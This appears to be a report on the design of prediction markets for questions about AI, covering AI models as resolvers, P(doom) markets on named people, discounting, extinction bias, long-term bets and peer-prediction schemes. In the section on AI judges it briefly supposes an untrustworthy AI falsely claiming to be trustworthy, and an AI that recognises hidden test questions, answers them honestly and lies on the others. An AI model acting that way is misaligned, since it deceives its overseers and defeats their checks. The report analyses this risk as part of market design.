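Kota does not report what the system cost to run, but the study gives a cost of about half a cent per question for a bot that UMA uses to suggest answers. Three models voting separately need three answers per question, and the discussion design needs six. Even six answers should cost little compared with several days of human argument.

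When all three models agreed and their average confidence was high, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. When they split two to one, their combined answer was right only 58% of the time. A platform could settle the first group automatically and send the rest to people. Kota chose the confidence cut-off using the same questions, so accuracy might be lower on new ones. The study also treated Kalshi's own settlements as the correct answers, so a model that rejected the first Oscars figure would have been marked wrong.

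### What changes over twenty years

Kota's questions all came due within months. With longer-range questions, the company that runs a model may withdraw it before the question is settled. A blockchain record would show which model the creator had promised to use, but would not keep that model running. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is safer, provided somebody keeps a copy and a machine that can run it.

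The old model would also have to interpret events from long after its training data ended. A model from 2026 might classify accurate reports from 2045 as fiction, or misinterpret words whose meaning had changed. By then people could use far more capable AI to write misleading articles, and could test them on the old model as often as they liked.

A creator can instead ask for "the best model available at the time". This avoids obsolescence, but traders cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and somebody has to decide which model is best. McCluskey planned to consult three leading AI systems, but the models he named in 2025 were outdated within about a year.

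Another difficulty with questions about AI is that the model may be judging its own maker. In a market on whether OpenAI has built AGI, an OpenAI model is an awkward judge, because the company controls the model's training and could benefit from the verdict. Using models from several companies would reduce that danger, but Kota's results show that they can still share errors.

The conflict is most serious when the question is whether AI is safe. Suppose traders think there is a 70% chance that advanced AI will be trustworthy, and that a trustworthy AI would say so. If an untrustworthy AI would also claim to be trustworthy half the time, the market settles YES with probability

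0.70 + (0.30 × 0.50) = 0.85

If the judge would always make that claim, YES is worth 1 however dangerous traders think AI will be, and the judgment is wrong in exactly the cases the market was meant to reveal.

### Forecasting a judge smarter than the traders

There is still a good case for leaving hard questions to a later, more capable AI. It could read far more evidence than a human panel, including company records made public since, and apply the same standard to thousands of markets. Creators would not have to anticipate every edge case. They could ask whether a company had really put corrigibility first, for example, instead of relying on how the company described its priorities.

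Traders who trust a judge much smarter than they are can forecast its conclusions without predicting its reasoning in detail. They only need to forecast the truth, as with any competent resolver. Similarly, a weak chess player who cannot guess a champion's next move can still predict that the champion will win.

This holds even if the judge will know much more than the trader. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 60% chance that a company concealed a dangerous test result, and the market will settle at the probability that a later AI assigns after examining the evidence. The AI might settle at 97% or at 5%. If the trader trusts the AI, its possible answers should average 60% when weighted by how likely the trader thinks each one is, so a fair price is 0.60. If the trader expected a higher average, they would already have reason to raise their own estimate.

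The objection is much stronger for questions about contested values. On Yudkowsky's question about an "okay outcome", a smarter judge might be convinced by arguments nobody has thought of yet that people had misunderstood what makes a future valuable. Traders would have to predict that verdict with little evidence about the judge, a system nobody has built.

Even on factual questions, people would have trouble overruling such a judge. If they could not follow its reasoning, they could not tell a brilliant conclusion from a mistake or a lie. A platform could test the AI by mixing in questions whose answers people already knew, without telling it which ones they were. A good record on those would justify more trust in its factual rulings, but an AI that recognised the test questions could answer them honestly and lie on the others.

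## One market followed from wording to payout

A Manifold user called TheAllMemeingEye created a market on how dangerous ten well-known people will think AI is shortly before superintelligence arrives. The question in Manifold's *What will be the P(doom) of these individuals* ends "when Manifold thinks ASI is <1y away". Each person is a separate answer and settles at the percentage that person gives, so a YES share pays that fraction of M1 and the ten prices need not add up to 100%. In July 2025 the prices were:

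| Person | Role | YES price |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founder of LessWrong | 95% |
| Scott Alexander | Author of Astral Codex Ten | 63% |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | 57% |
| Toby Ord | Philosopher | 55% |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder of OpenAI | 50% |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 41% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep-learning pioneer | 41% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep-learning pioneer | 41% |
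| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 24% |
| Yann LeCun | Deep-learning pioneer | 20% |

The rules define P(doom) as the probability that misaligned ASI, meaning ASI with harmful aims of its own, wipes out humanity. This definition excludes a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon, and a future in which people survive but lose control of society.

### A trigger made from another market's price

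The market is due to be settled as soon as another Manifold market meets four requirements. That market must be about whether ASI will exist before a deadline less than a year away, use a definition of ASI at least as strict as this market's, and have 50 or more traders. Its price must also have been above 50% for most of the past month.

Anyone can check this date against a price history, without testing an AI or interpreting a company's announcement. The market can also settle before ASI arrives, so traders who expected alarm among the ten can collect their mana even if ASI later kills everyone.

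The title, "Manifold thinks ASI is <1y away", is a stronger claim than the rule requires, which is only that traders put the chance slightly above even. If the price is 55% and well calibrated, ASI will not arrive within the year in 45 out of 100 such cases, but the market will have settled anyway. A short burst of excitement could be enough to meet the requirement. A market at 51% for 16 days and 20% for 14 days would qualify, although its average for the month would be 37%.

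Somebody could also push the price. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly raised the price by five points, lowered it by five points or left it alone in each of 817 Manifold markets. No push cost more than M200. Other traders had undone about a quarter of the effect after a week and 31% after 30 days, and some of it was still visible after 60 days. At that rate, a push from 48% to 53% would leave the price at about 51.5% a month later, enough to set off the trigger.

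Requiring 50 traders gives only modest protection. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, which had 56 on average, 37% of the push had faded after a week. A price pushed up by the same amount from 48% would still have been above 51% a week later.

In a pool that would hold 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares at 50%, a trader could push the price from 15% to 50% with about M580, less than a new user gets for free. A push that large would be harder to sustain than a smaller one because others would have good reason to bet against it, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large pushes are also less persuasive. A trader might still try it. For example, someone who holds NO on LeCun, and believes he would say "negligible" today but might change his mind later, gains by making the market settle today.

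### Why the trigger might never fire

Only a market with a strict enough definition of ASI counts. TheAllMemeingEye's definition requires ASI to beat every unenhanced human at every cognitive task. The best-known candidates are in RemNi's series, which includes Manifold's *Will we get ASI before 2031?*, a market with 63 traders in April 2025. Its definition is hard to compare with TheAllMemeingEye's because one sentence uses a looser standard, surpassing humans in "virtually all domains of interest", while another requires ASI to be superior to the best human minds "in every field". TheAllMemeingEye would have to decide whether the market qualifies.

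RemNi's prices also show how seldom ASI might look imminent. In April 2025 traders gave ASI a 24% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 33% chance of arriving before 2031. If 2030 began without ASI, the implied chance of its arriving that year would be

(0.33 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.12

The same calculation gives at most 13% for any year up to 2035, although traders thought ASI was more likely than not to arrive by then. News can move the price far from 12%, but if 12% is the average of its possible values at the start of 2030, the chance that it will be above 50% then is less than a quarter. ASI could easily arrive without having been the favourite for a month.

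Yearly deadlines cause another delay. Suppose that in March traders start to believe that ASI has a 55% chance of arriving in any twelve-month period. The market ending that December has only ten months left, so it should trade at about 49%, falling to about 33% by July. The next year's market is not within a year of its deadline until January. The trigger would then fire about ten months after traders reached the view it is meant to detect, and ASI might already exist by then.

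In May 2026 the trigger still looked distant, with even AGI before 2028 at only 15% on Manifold.

Other creators have made different choices. In mr_mino's list of predictions for 2026 on Manifold, "Metaculus will predict AGI before 2030" counts if the estimate falls before 2030 on even one day of the year. Another Manifold market relies on monthly polls of users about whether superintelligence has been achieved. A rich trader can't change a poll result by moving a price, but such a poll comes after superintelligence has arrived instead of before.

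### Turning words into percentages

Once the trigger fires, the resolver looks for what each person has said publicly in the past year, or may ask them directly. A person who gives no number still counts, because the rules convert statements such as these:

| Statement | Settles at |
|---|---|
| Doom is "practically guaranteed" | 99% |
| Survival is a toss-up | 50% |
| There is a "small but significant" risk | 10% |
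| The risks are negligible | 1% |

This settlement rule works for people who avoid giving numbers. One commenter on Manifold noted that Yudkowsky doesn't think P(doom) is a great metric. He could refuse to state one, and the market could still settle at 99% if he said that everyone is almost certain to die.

The scale has nothing between 10% and 50%, or between 50% and 99%, so the resolver has to improvise for a phrase like "very likely". In the health studies pooled by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people took it to mean 84% on average. The European Food Safety Authority's official scale, reproduced in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, puts it at 90–95%. Official scales generally give ranges because a phrase rarely has one exact value. More than 5,000 people took Kucharski's quiz on such phrases, described in *There's a realistic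 possibility you'll read this*, and they sometimes interpreted the same words very differently.

"Possible" is the hardest of these words to convert to a percentage. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to put numbers on eleven expressions and compared the answers with older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but they put "possible" at about 51% on average, against 37% for people, and their answers varied more for it than for any other expression. People tend to split into two groups, one near zero and the other near 50%. If LeCun said that extinction was "possible", a language model acting as resolver might pay YES holders 0.14 a share more than a typical survey average would justify, and LeCun might have meant neither figure.

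His actual statements are hard to convert to a percentage for other reasons. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), LeCun considers any estimate a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". To convert that, a resolver would need a probability for nuclear holocaust and a meaning for "a lot". The following month LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). That is easier to convert, since it presumably means "negligible", or 1%. The headline's "zero concerns" doesn't justify 0%, because in the article LeCun uses those words about recent incidents of AI agents misbehaving, not about extinction.

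### The Emmett Shear rule for ranges

Many people give a range instead of a single number. TheAllMemeingEye's rules don't cover ranges, but another market's rules do. Manifold's *P(Doom)* market on Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, settles on the next figure Shear states publicly. A range of 15 percentage points or less counts as its midpoint, so 10–25% becomes 17.5%. A wider range, such as 2–50%, doesn't count, and the market doesn't settle until Shear says something more definite.

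The midpoint of 2–50% is 26%, which would misrepresent somebody who meant "I have very little idea". Ignoring such a wide range avoids inventing an opinion, but the cut-off is abrupt, because a range of 10–25% settles the market and 10–26% does not. With this rule, the market records Shear's opinion only when he is fairly sure of it.

Under the same midpoint rule, Hinton's 10–20% and Amodei's 10–25%, both quoted by Axios, would become 15% and 17.5%. TheAllMemeingEye could use the rule for narrow ranges in the ten-person market, but could not keep that market open until someone says something usable, as Shear's market can, because it needs an opinion from around the time of the trigger.

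The Shear market also leaves the meaning of P(doom) to Shear. TheAllMemeingEye defines the term, which makes the ten answers comparable but rules out many of the figures people give. Amodei's estimate, for example, is for a "catastrophic outcome", which could include disasters that most people survive.

### What 100 shares in LeCun's answer pay

Suppose a trader buys 100 YES shares on LeCun at the July 2025 price of 20% without moving the price. The shares cost M20. The table also shows the opposite bet, 100 NO shares for M80.

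| How LeCun's answer settles | 100 YES shares | 100 NO shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Pay M1 (loss of M19) | Pay M99 (gain of M19) |
| 10% | Pay M10 (loss of M10) | Pay M90 (gain of M10) |
| 50% | Pay M50 (gain of M30) | Pay M50 (loss of M30) |
| Void, because he is silent | Return M20 | Return M80 |

A YES buyer can lose money even if LeCun becomes more worried. If he moved from "negligible" to "small but significant", a striking change given his record, the buyer would still lose half the stake. The buyer profits only if the resolver reads his statement as more than 20%.

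If LeCun could only answer "negligible" (1%) or "toss-up" (50%), a price of 20% would be fair for traders who saw a 39% chance of "toss-up", because 0.39 × 50 + 0.61 × 1 is about 20. That is a high chance of "toss-up" for LeCun. Traders may have expected the approach of ASI to change his mind, or too few of them may have tried to correct the price. His price on Manifold was 10% at another time, but the date is uncertain.

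If LeCun doesn't answer, the trader loses nothing except time. But if he would be more likely to refuse to answer when alarmed than when relaxed, the price will be too low, as with other selective voiding.

### Neither a present opinion nor the chance of doom

These prices can be far from what a person says today, as Bengio's answer shows. In July 2023, according to Manifold's *P(Doom)* market on him, Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%, based partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade. If he multiplied his inputs together, his estimate for a world in which AI does reach that level was 40%. The July 2025 price of 41% is therefore compatible with Bengio not having changed his mind. Near the trigger, there is much less doubt about whether advanced AI will arrive, so the same view of the danger produces a higher estimate.

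People's views of the danger may change too. If ASI ever looks a few months away, researchers may by then have solved the main safety problems, or AI agents may have caused a disaster. The price averages over these possibilities and leaves out cases where the trigger condition is never met. It also depends on traders' guesses about how the resolver will interpret a vague remark.

The prices are even worse measures of the chance of catastrophe. Ten prices between 20% and 95% can't all be the probability of the same event. Their average is 49%, but that depends on whom TheAllMemeingEye chose to include. Leaving out Yudkowsky would lower it to 44% without changing the actual risk. A trader who thinks Yudkowsky is completely wrong about AI still has reason to buy YES at 95% if they expect him to say 99%.

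### Three clauses rewritten

The trigger depends on whichever market happens to be the most excitable, and has no final date. A sturdier version would be:

> The trigger is the first day on which the market probability of ASI within a year has averaged above 50% over the past 60 days in each of two named series of ASI markets. The two series are run by different people, and each has a deadline every three months. If the trigger has not occurred by the end of 2045, all answers are void.

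A manipulator would have to keep two prices up for longer, and the time of year would matter less. But two people would have to keep the series going for as long as two decades, and quarterly deadlines would spread the same traders over four times as many markets. The longer average could also delay the trigger by several weeks when ASI may be only months away.

The clause on statements allows a remark from eleven months before the trigger, possibly before any of the evidence that made ASI look close. It also leaves ranges and most phrases to the resolver. It could say:

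> On the trigger date, the creator asks all ten people the same question, using this market's definition, and gives them 60 days to reply. A range of 15 points or less counts as its midpoint. If a reply is a wider range or has no numbers, three people who hold no shares each choose a number, and their median counts.

The ten answers would then concern the same event at about the same time. But somebody has to find the three people, and chief executives may ignore a message from a user of a play-money site. More answers would depend on the rule for silence, which at present reads that an answer "may resolve n/a". "May" leaves traders unsure whether they will get a refund. The Manifold market on Bengio has a firmer rule, under which it settles at his earlier 20% if he dies without stating a new figure. Adapted to ten people, it would be:

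> If a person has died or does not reply, the answer settles at their last public statement, converted in the same way. The answer is void only if no such statement exists.

This would leave fewer void answers but mix old opinions into the price. Suppose traders expect LeCun's answer to average 20% if he replies, think there is a 30% chance he won't, and know that his last statement counts as 1%. A YES share would then be worth 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.14. That is six points lower than under the refund rule, even though traders expect the same answer from LeCun in both cases.

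## Long waits and the value of money after advanced AI

The rewritten version of TheAllMemeingEye's market could run until the end of 2045, so a trader who buys a share in 2026 might wait 19 years for the payout. The payout might also arrive just as superintelligence changes what money is good for. Both possibilities affect what a share is worth today, even to a trader with a perfect forecast.

### What a ten-year wait costs

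Money that earns 5% a year grows by 63% in ten years. A certain payout of 1 in ten years is therefore worth only

1 / 1.05^10 ≈ 0.61

today. Economists call this adjustment discounting. Over 19 years the figure falls to 0.40. For a market that settles in 2101, when the ladder on researchers' median P(doom) closes, it is less than 0.03.

Discounting lowers the value of both YES and NO shares, so it does not simply lower the price of YES. Suppose a trader puts the chance of YES at 60% in a market that settles in ten years, and applies a discount factor of 0.61. A YES share is then worth about 0.37 (0.6 × 0.61) and a NO share about 0.25 (0.4 × 0.61). NO costs 0.25 when YES costs 0.75, so the trader does better to stay out whenever YES costs between 0.37 and 0.75. If the market settled tomorrow, the same trader would have a reason to trade at any price except 0.60.

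Two people who bet against each other put in 1 unit between them and get 1 back, when it would have grown to 1.63 elsewhere. Both can expect to do better by betting only if their estimates are at least 63 percentage points apart, such as 85% and 20%. In a market that settles in a year, a gap of just over five points is enough.

Long waits also pull prices towards 0.50. Suppose YES costs 0.10. A trader who thinks the probability is 15% expects to turn 0.10 into 0.15, a return of 50%. A trader who thinks it is 5% has to pay 0.90 for NO and expects to get 0.95, a return of less than 6% over the whole wait. The first return may justify waiting several years but the second does not, so an unlikely event can stay overpriced even when most traders know it is overpriced. The economist Werner Antweiler worked out this effect in 2012.

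### An experiment on paying interest

One remedy is to pay traders interest while they wait. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested this using copies of the language model GPT-5.2 as traders. Each simulated market had ten traders with $10,000 each. Maresca told five of them that they had a high tolerance for risk and the other five that they had a medium tolerance.

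The traders did not know the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. Each privately learned the number of successes in 200 random draws made with that probability. They then traded for ten rounds and divided their remaining cash between a safe investment and a riskier one resembling the stock market.

Maresca varied two things. The market settled after either four days or two years, and traders either did or did not earn interest on the current value of their shares. Over two years the safe investment returned 8% and the risky one 20% on average, while over four days both returned almost nothing. Interest on shares matched the safe rate. Each of the four combinations ran 100 times, with these results at the end of trading:

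| Market | Average price error | Share of wealth in the market | Gap between best offers to buy and sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 74.9% | 1.3 cents |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 16.9% | 2.7 cents |
| Four days, interest | 2.0 points | 74.4% | 1.1 cents |
| Two years, interest | 2.1 points | 61.6% | 2.3 cents |

Without interest, the longer wait drove most of the money out of the market but added only 0.72 percentage points to the price error. Interest brought most of the money back and removed about 83% of the added error. The effect on participation is much clearer than the 83% figure, because the data are consistent with interest removing anything from a small part of the added error to all of it.

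The price error is surprisingly small. Antweiler's theory, adapted to this set-up, predicts an error of about six points. In a study of the former exchange Intrade, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days to run. Maresca suggests that such studies overstate the effect of waiting because distant events are also harder to forecast.

Another explanation is that the simulated traders were given their information. Ten traders with 200 draws each can price an event well even if they stake little money. In a real market on AI in 2040, somebody has to spend weeks studying the question first, and a long wait makes that work less rewarding. After a pilot run, Maresca also dropped traders with a low tolerance for risk because they rarely entered the market. The experiment is good evidence that paying interest attracts money, but it cannot show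 that interest would lead traders to do the research.

### Interest and loans on the main sites

On October 10, 2024, Kalshi began paying interest on cash and open positions at 4.05% a year. The rate was 3.50% in early December 2026. According to Kalshi, interest accrues daily on the value of a user's account at the last traded prices. Only eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 can receive it.

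Polymarket pays a "holding reward" of 4.00% a year, but only in markets it selects. It randomly samples the value of each user's positions once an hour and pays daily. According to an older Polymarket page, the reward is meant to keep long-term prices accurate and is paid from the company's own treasury. The 13 eligible events listed there include the 2028 US presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin will leave office before 2027, but none is about AI.

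At a rate of 4%, two people betting against each other in a ten-year market would together collect 4 cents a year on each dollar they had jointly staked. If they reinvested it at 5%, their estimates would need to differ by only about 13 points instead of 63. But both companies can change their rates at any time, so nobody buying a share that settles in 2045 can count on the interest. The interest also falls with the share price, so someone who pays $500 for 1,000 shares and sees the price halve earns interest on $250.

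Manifold instead lets every user claim an interest-free loan each day worth 1–3% of their positions. Paying members can also take out margin loans at 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year. When a market settles or the trader sells, Manifold deducts the loan from the proceeds. A trader who has borrowed heavily and lost can end up with a negative balance.

These loans help people who spread their mana widely. Loans against any single market can't exceed 5% of the trader's equity (the value of their positions minus what they owe). A trader with M1,000 in one market on superintelligence can borrow only about M50 against it. A trader who spread the same sum evenly over 20 markets could gradually borrow up to M1,000, as long as the borrowed mana went into further positions. A market also needs more than ten traders to qualify, and the market on whether Metaculus' harder AGI question is too weak had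 only seven in April 2026.

One Manifold creator pointed out that, with free loans, somebody who knew the world would end before 2030 could borrow against shares in later markets and never have to repay. That person would lose nothing by waiting, though the shares would never pay out.

### When winnings matter less than losses

This report has so far assumed that a unit of money is worth the same to a trader whatever the answer to the question. That is close enough to true for a market on the weather. But in a market on whether AI will transform the economy, the event that makes a YES share pay out also changes what the payout can buy.

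Let v1 be the value to a trader of a unit of money if A happens, and v0 its value otherwise. Someone who buys YES at price p is 1 − p richer if A happens and p poorer if it does not. The trader breaks even when

P(A) × (1 − p) × v1 = (1 − P(A)) × p × v0

which gives a price of

p = P(A)v1 / (P(A)v1 + (1 − P(A))v0)

When v1 and v0 are equal, the price is P(A), as usual. For a trader who puts the chance of A at 30%, other values give very different prices:

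| Value of money if A happens, compared with otherwise | Break-even price |
|---|---|
| Three times as much | 56% |
| The same | 30% |
| Half as much | 18% |
| A tenth as much | 4% |
| Nothing | 0% |

The formula applies to money the trader would have kept anyway. Those savings also lose most of their value if A happens, so the trader gives up little by staking them in that case. A trader who would otherwise have spent the stake on a holiday gives up its full value today. If this trader gives A a 30% chance and money is worth a tenth as much after A, a YES share is worth 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to them, and a NO share is worth 0.70. Even without discounting, they have no reason to trade at any price between 3% and 30%.

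### Extinction and abundance

Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody is left to spend the winnings. v1 is then zero, so YES is worth nothing to someone who intends to hold it to the end, whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of ways to reward honest answers, gives the example of a forecaster whom a company will pay only at the end of the quarter. The forecaster should always say the chance of bankruptcy is zero, since a bankrupt company will not pay anyone.

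Discounting can keep the price of extinction above zero, although this argument seems to imply that it should fall to zero. Imagine a market on whether AI will cause human extinction within ten years, with YES at 20%. A NO share costs 0.80 and pays 1 if humanity survives, while 0.80 invested at 5% would grow to 1.30. Even someone certain of survival would do better to invest the money than to buy NO. At that rate, NO becomes worth buying only when YES costs more than about 39%. Any price below that can persist because neither side has a reason to trade, so a price of 2% or 30% would be very weak evidence of what traders believe.

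Traders who plan to sell early can still profit. Someone who expects public alarm about AI to grow might buy YES at 2% and sell at 6%. The price then reflects expected alarm, which makes the market a Keynesian beauty contest, like Yudkowsky's "okay outcome" market.

Abundance has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose advanced AI made everybody ten times richer. If people value money logarithmically, as in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's basic model, an extra dollar would be worth a tenth as much to them. A market on whether AI will cause such a boom could trade at 4% even if every trader thought the chance was 30%.

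Money might instead matter more after AGI. If AI replaced most paid work, people could depend on their savings, and a trader might value a dollar three times as much in that future. This much uncertainty about v1 makes it difficult to infer traders' beliefs from a price. A price of 10% could come from traders who put the chance at 4% and think money will matter three times as much, or from traders who put it at 53% and think money will matter a tenth as much.

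The bias largely disappears when money has about the same value under every answer that can settle the market. Yudkowsky's market counts only if AGI has an okay outcome. Money may matter little in such a future, but it would probably matter equally little whether the outcome was okay because of safer AI or slower progress. Readers can therefore compare the prices of the different reasons, although traders have less to gain from getting them right.

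Mana's value also depends on whether people still care about Manifold. Winning M1,000 in 2045 is worth something to a trader only if the site still exists and a large balance still impresses other people.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Somebody who expects the world to end can still benefit from a bet that pays them beforehand. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. As Caplan (2017) explains, Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI not aligned with human aims ends the world before January 1, 2030. If biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date, Caplan wins. If either man dies, his heirs take over his side of the bet.

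The odds depend on what Caplan could have earned elsewhere. Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan regarded the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below that. If he could have earned 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would have grown to $129. He then gains on average if the chance of being repaid is above 65%, so the bet is equivalent to a price of about 35% on the end of the world. With a return of zero, the price would be 50%.

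In a comment, Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the bet as a strong statement of belief, so his acceptance does not show that he put the chance above 35%. He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, so he was trying, partly as a joke, to use Caplan's record to save the world. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from an ordinary loan. Another commenter thought that if Caplan lost, it would most likely be because one side forgot to settle or didn't bother.

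Greg Colbourn, who is also very worried about AI, later accepted the same terms for a larger amount. According to Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. He had less time than Yudkowsky before repaying double, so he was in effect borrowing at a higher interest rate.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar bet on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and would have about a 90% chance of causing doom. The other bettor guessed the risk of human extinction was one in ten million a year and wanted to win money for animal welfare. The €10,000 went straight to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

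Critics told Colbourn that he could have donated to PauseAI himself instead of setting aside twice the sum to repay the bet. He replied that the only loans he could get were secured on cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest, and that a large public bet would attract attention. He also offered to bet up to $250,000, but had trouble finding a way to guarantee repayment. This is a general problem when the optimist pays first, because the optimist wants proof that the money will be there in 2030, but a pessimist who locks it away as security can't spend it before the world ends.

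Paying pessimists in advance is even harder for a market, because it matches strangers, while Caplan could choose someone with a reputation to protect. An exchange would have to lend to people who expect never to repay, and then collect from them years later.

Betting on safety measures avoids the need for credit. One commenter suggested that people who fear AI should buy YES on events that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centres. They would then win money in the futures where they most expected to need it. However, if money is worth twice as much to these buyers when the moratorium passes, they will pay up to 33% for something they think has a 20% chance. The price would then be too high, just as the price of extinction is too low, because the value of money depends on the outcome.

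A commenter on Caplan's post had made a different bet with Yudkowsky. In 2008 the commenter paid him $10 in return for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates unaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the commenter breaks even on average if the chance of both happening is 1%.

### Ozzie Gooen's plan to wait for AGI

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, has proposed that forecasters record predictions now on questions that nobody can currently settle, such as how much good a particular charity has done. Once AGI existed, it would work out the answers and the organisers would pay the best forecasters. Gooen's critics were more concerned about whether anybody would make the forecasts than about whether the AGI's answers could be trusted, which the earlier discussion of AI judges covered.

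The writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists a quick settlement and a high chance of reaching one among the things a prediction market needs, and one critic argued that Gooen's plan has neither. The wait could last many years, and Gooen said only that the chance of settlement was above 20%. The critic argued that any chance of no payout works like a tax on the rewards of forecasting research, which would be 80% if the chance of settling were 20%. Good forecasters would also have to wait years to learn from their mistakes or reinvest their winnings.

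Gooen replied that the reason for the missing payout matters. He imagined learning that there was a 50% chance of everyone dying in a week, and being offered an investment that costs $50 now and pays $70 in two weeks. Somebody who was not going to spend all their savings within the week would lose nothing by investing, even though the average payout is $35, which is $15 less than the investment costs. The $50 would be useless to them if everyone died, and they would have $70 otherwise.

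His example applies the earlier formula, and it is correct for savings. It is less convincing for effort, because a forecaster who spends a week on research loses that week in every future, including those that end in catastrophe. It also doesn't help if there is no payout because AGI is late. In that case the money would still have been useful, and the critic's tax applies in full unless the organisers return the stakes.

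Forecasts can still be honest when they might never pay out. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty even if there is only a small chance that anyone will ever check the answer. That small chance lowers every expected score by the same proportion, so anyone who answers still does best by answering honestly. This fails if checking is more likely under one answer than another, as with questions about extinction.

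Gooen suggested that donors could subsidise the forecasts heavily and invest the prize money in shares during the wait. He was more confident in small groups of forecasters with excellent records, who would not need to bet. The critic thought that a market with these delays could not get even six people to make a serious effort. Despite this disagreement, both gave the idea low odds. Gooen gave it a 2% chance of being considered useful within ten years, and the critic gave less than a 4% chance that it would add more than $1 million in value over paying some clever people for their opinions.

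### Chained markets

Another participant in the same discussion proposed splitting one long market into a chain of short ones. The 2027 market would settle at the price of the 2028 market, the 2028 market at the price of the 2029 market, and so on. Only the last market would settle on the real answer. Traders would get their money back every year and could spend it before any catastrophe.

The critic objected that errors could persist throughout the chain. Suppose the right price is 0.60, but every market in a five-year chain trades at 0.30. A trader who notices the mistake buys at 0.30 in the first year, but the market settles at the next one's price, which is also 0.30, so the trader gains nothing. The same thing happens each year until the last market, which pays 0.60 on average. To profit from the correction, the trader must keep buying for five years, which is as long as they would have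 to wait without the chain.

The proposer answered that prices might improve gradually. In this example, if the error shrinks by a tenth in the first year, the price rises from 0.30 to 0.33, a 10% return that beats a savings account. The chain therefore works as long as traders expect later traders to correct the price. The same is true of an ordinary long-running market, since anyone can sell after a year at the price at that time. The chain's main advantage is that traders do not have to find a buyer.

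AI questions have a further difficulty, because the last market should come about a year before AGI and nobody knows when that will be. If traders can't tell which market is the last, every price is a forecast of another price. A chain also can't remove the bias in a question about extinction. Traders in the last market would still see no point in holding YES to the end, so traders in the market before it would forecast that distorted price, and so on back to the first.

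### Paying forecasters by one another's forecasts

Peer prediction methods pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's, so nobody ever has to find out the truth. The simplest version pays two people if they agree, but that encourages them to give the obvious answer. In Lehmann's example, an expert labelling a photograph of an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" if they doubt that others will recognise the species.

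Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that rewards the expert for sharing what they know. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds their own evidence and enters a probability.
2. After every forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability, such as 2%. Nobody knows in advance who will be last.
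3. When the market ends, the last forecast becomes the reference, which stands in for the true answer.
4. The last few forecasters, including the one who set the reference, receive a flat fee.
5. Everyone else receives a payment for moving the forecast closer to the reference, or loses money for moving it away.

If the previous forecast was q₀, the new one is q and the reference is r, the payment is

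r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

For example, when the previous forecast was 40% and the reference turns out to be 70%, a forecaster receives these amounts:

| New forecast | Payment |
|---|---|
| 40% (no change) | 0 |
| 60% | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.03 |

The forecaster does best by entering the figure they expect the reference to be. That should be their own honest estimate, because the last forecaster will know everything this one has revealed, plus the evidence of everyone in between. A trader can forecast a well-informed judge for the same reason.

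The flat fee addresses an incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster near the end could influence the reference, and might earn more by pushing it towards certainty than by reporting honestly. Enough independent evidence between a forecaster and the reference outweighs any exaggeration. Srinivasan and colleagues calculate how many people must come in between for honesty to be strictly the best strategy, provided everyone else is honest too. This number can be a problem in a small market. If it were 20 and the market had a 2% chance of ending after each forecast, the market would end with 20 forecasts or fewer about a third of the time, and everyone would receive only the flat fee.

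The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, and they all know this about each other.
- They start from the same probability before seeing any evidence, so they differ only because their evidence differs.
- Once the true answer is given, one person's evidence reveals nothing more about another's.
- Everyone has at least some useful evidence, and nobody's is overwhelming.

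Researchers who disagree about P(doom) violate at least two of these conditions. Yudkowsky and LeCun have read many of the same arguments, so most of their disagreement can't come from different evidence. Researchers also learn from the same papers and from each other. If they all share a mistake, the last forecast will contain it too, and the market will reward people for repeating it.

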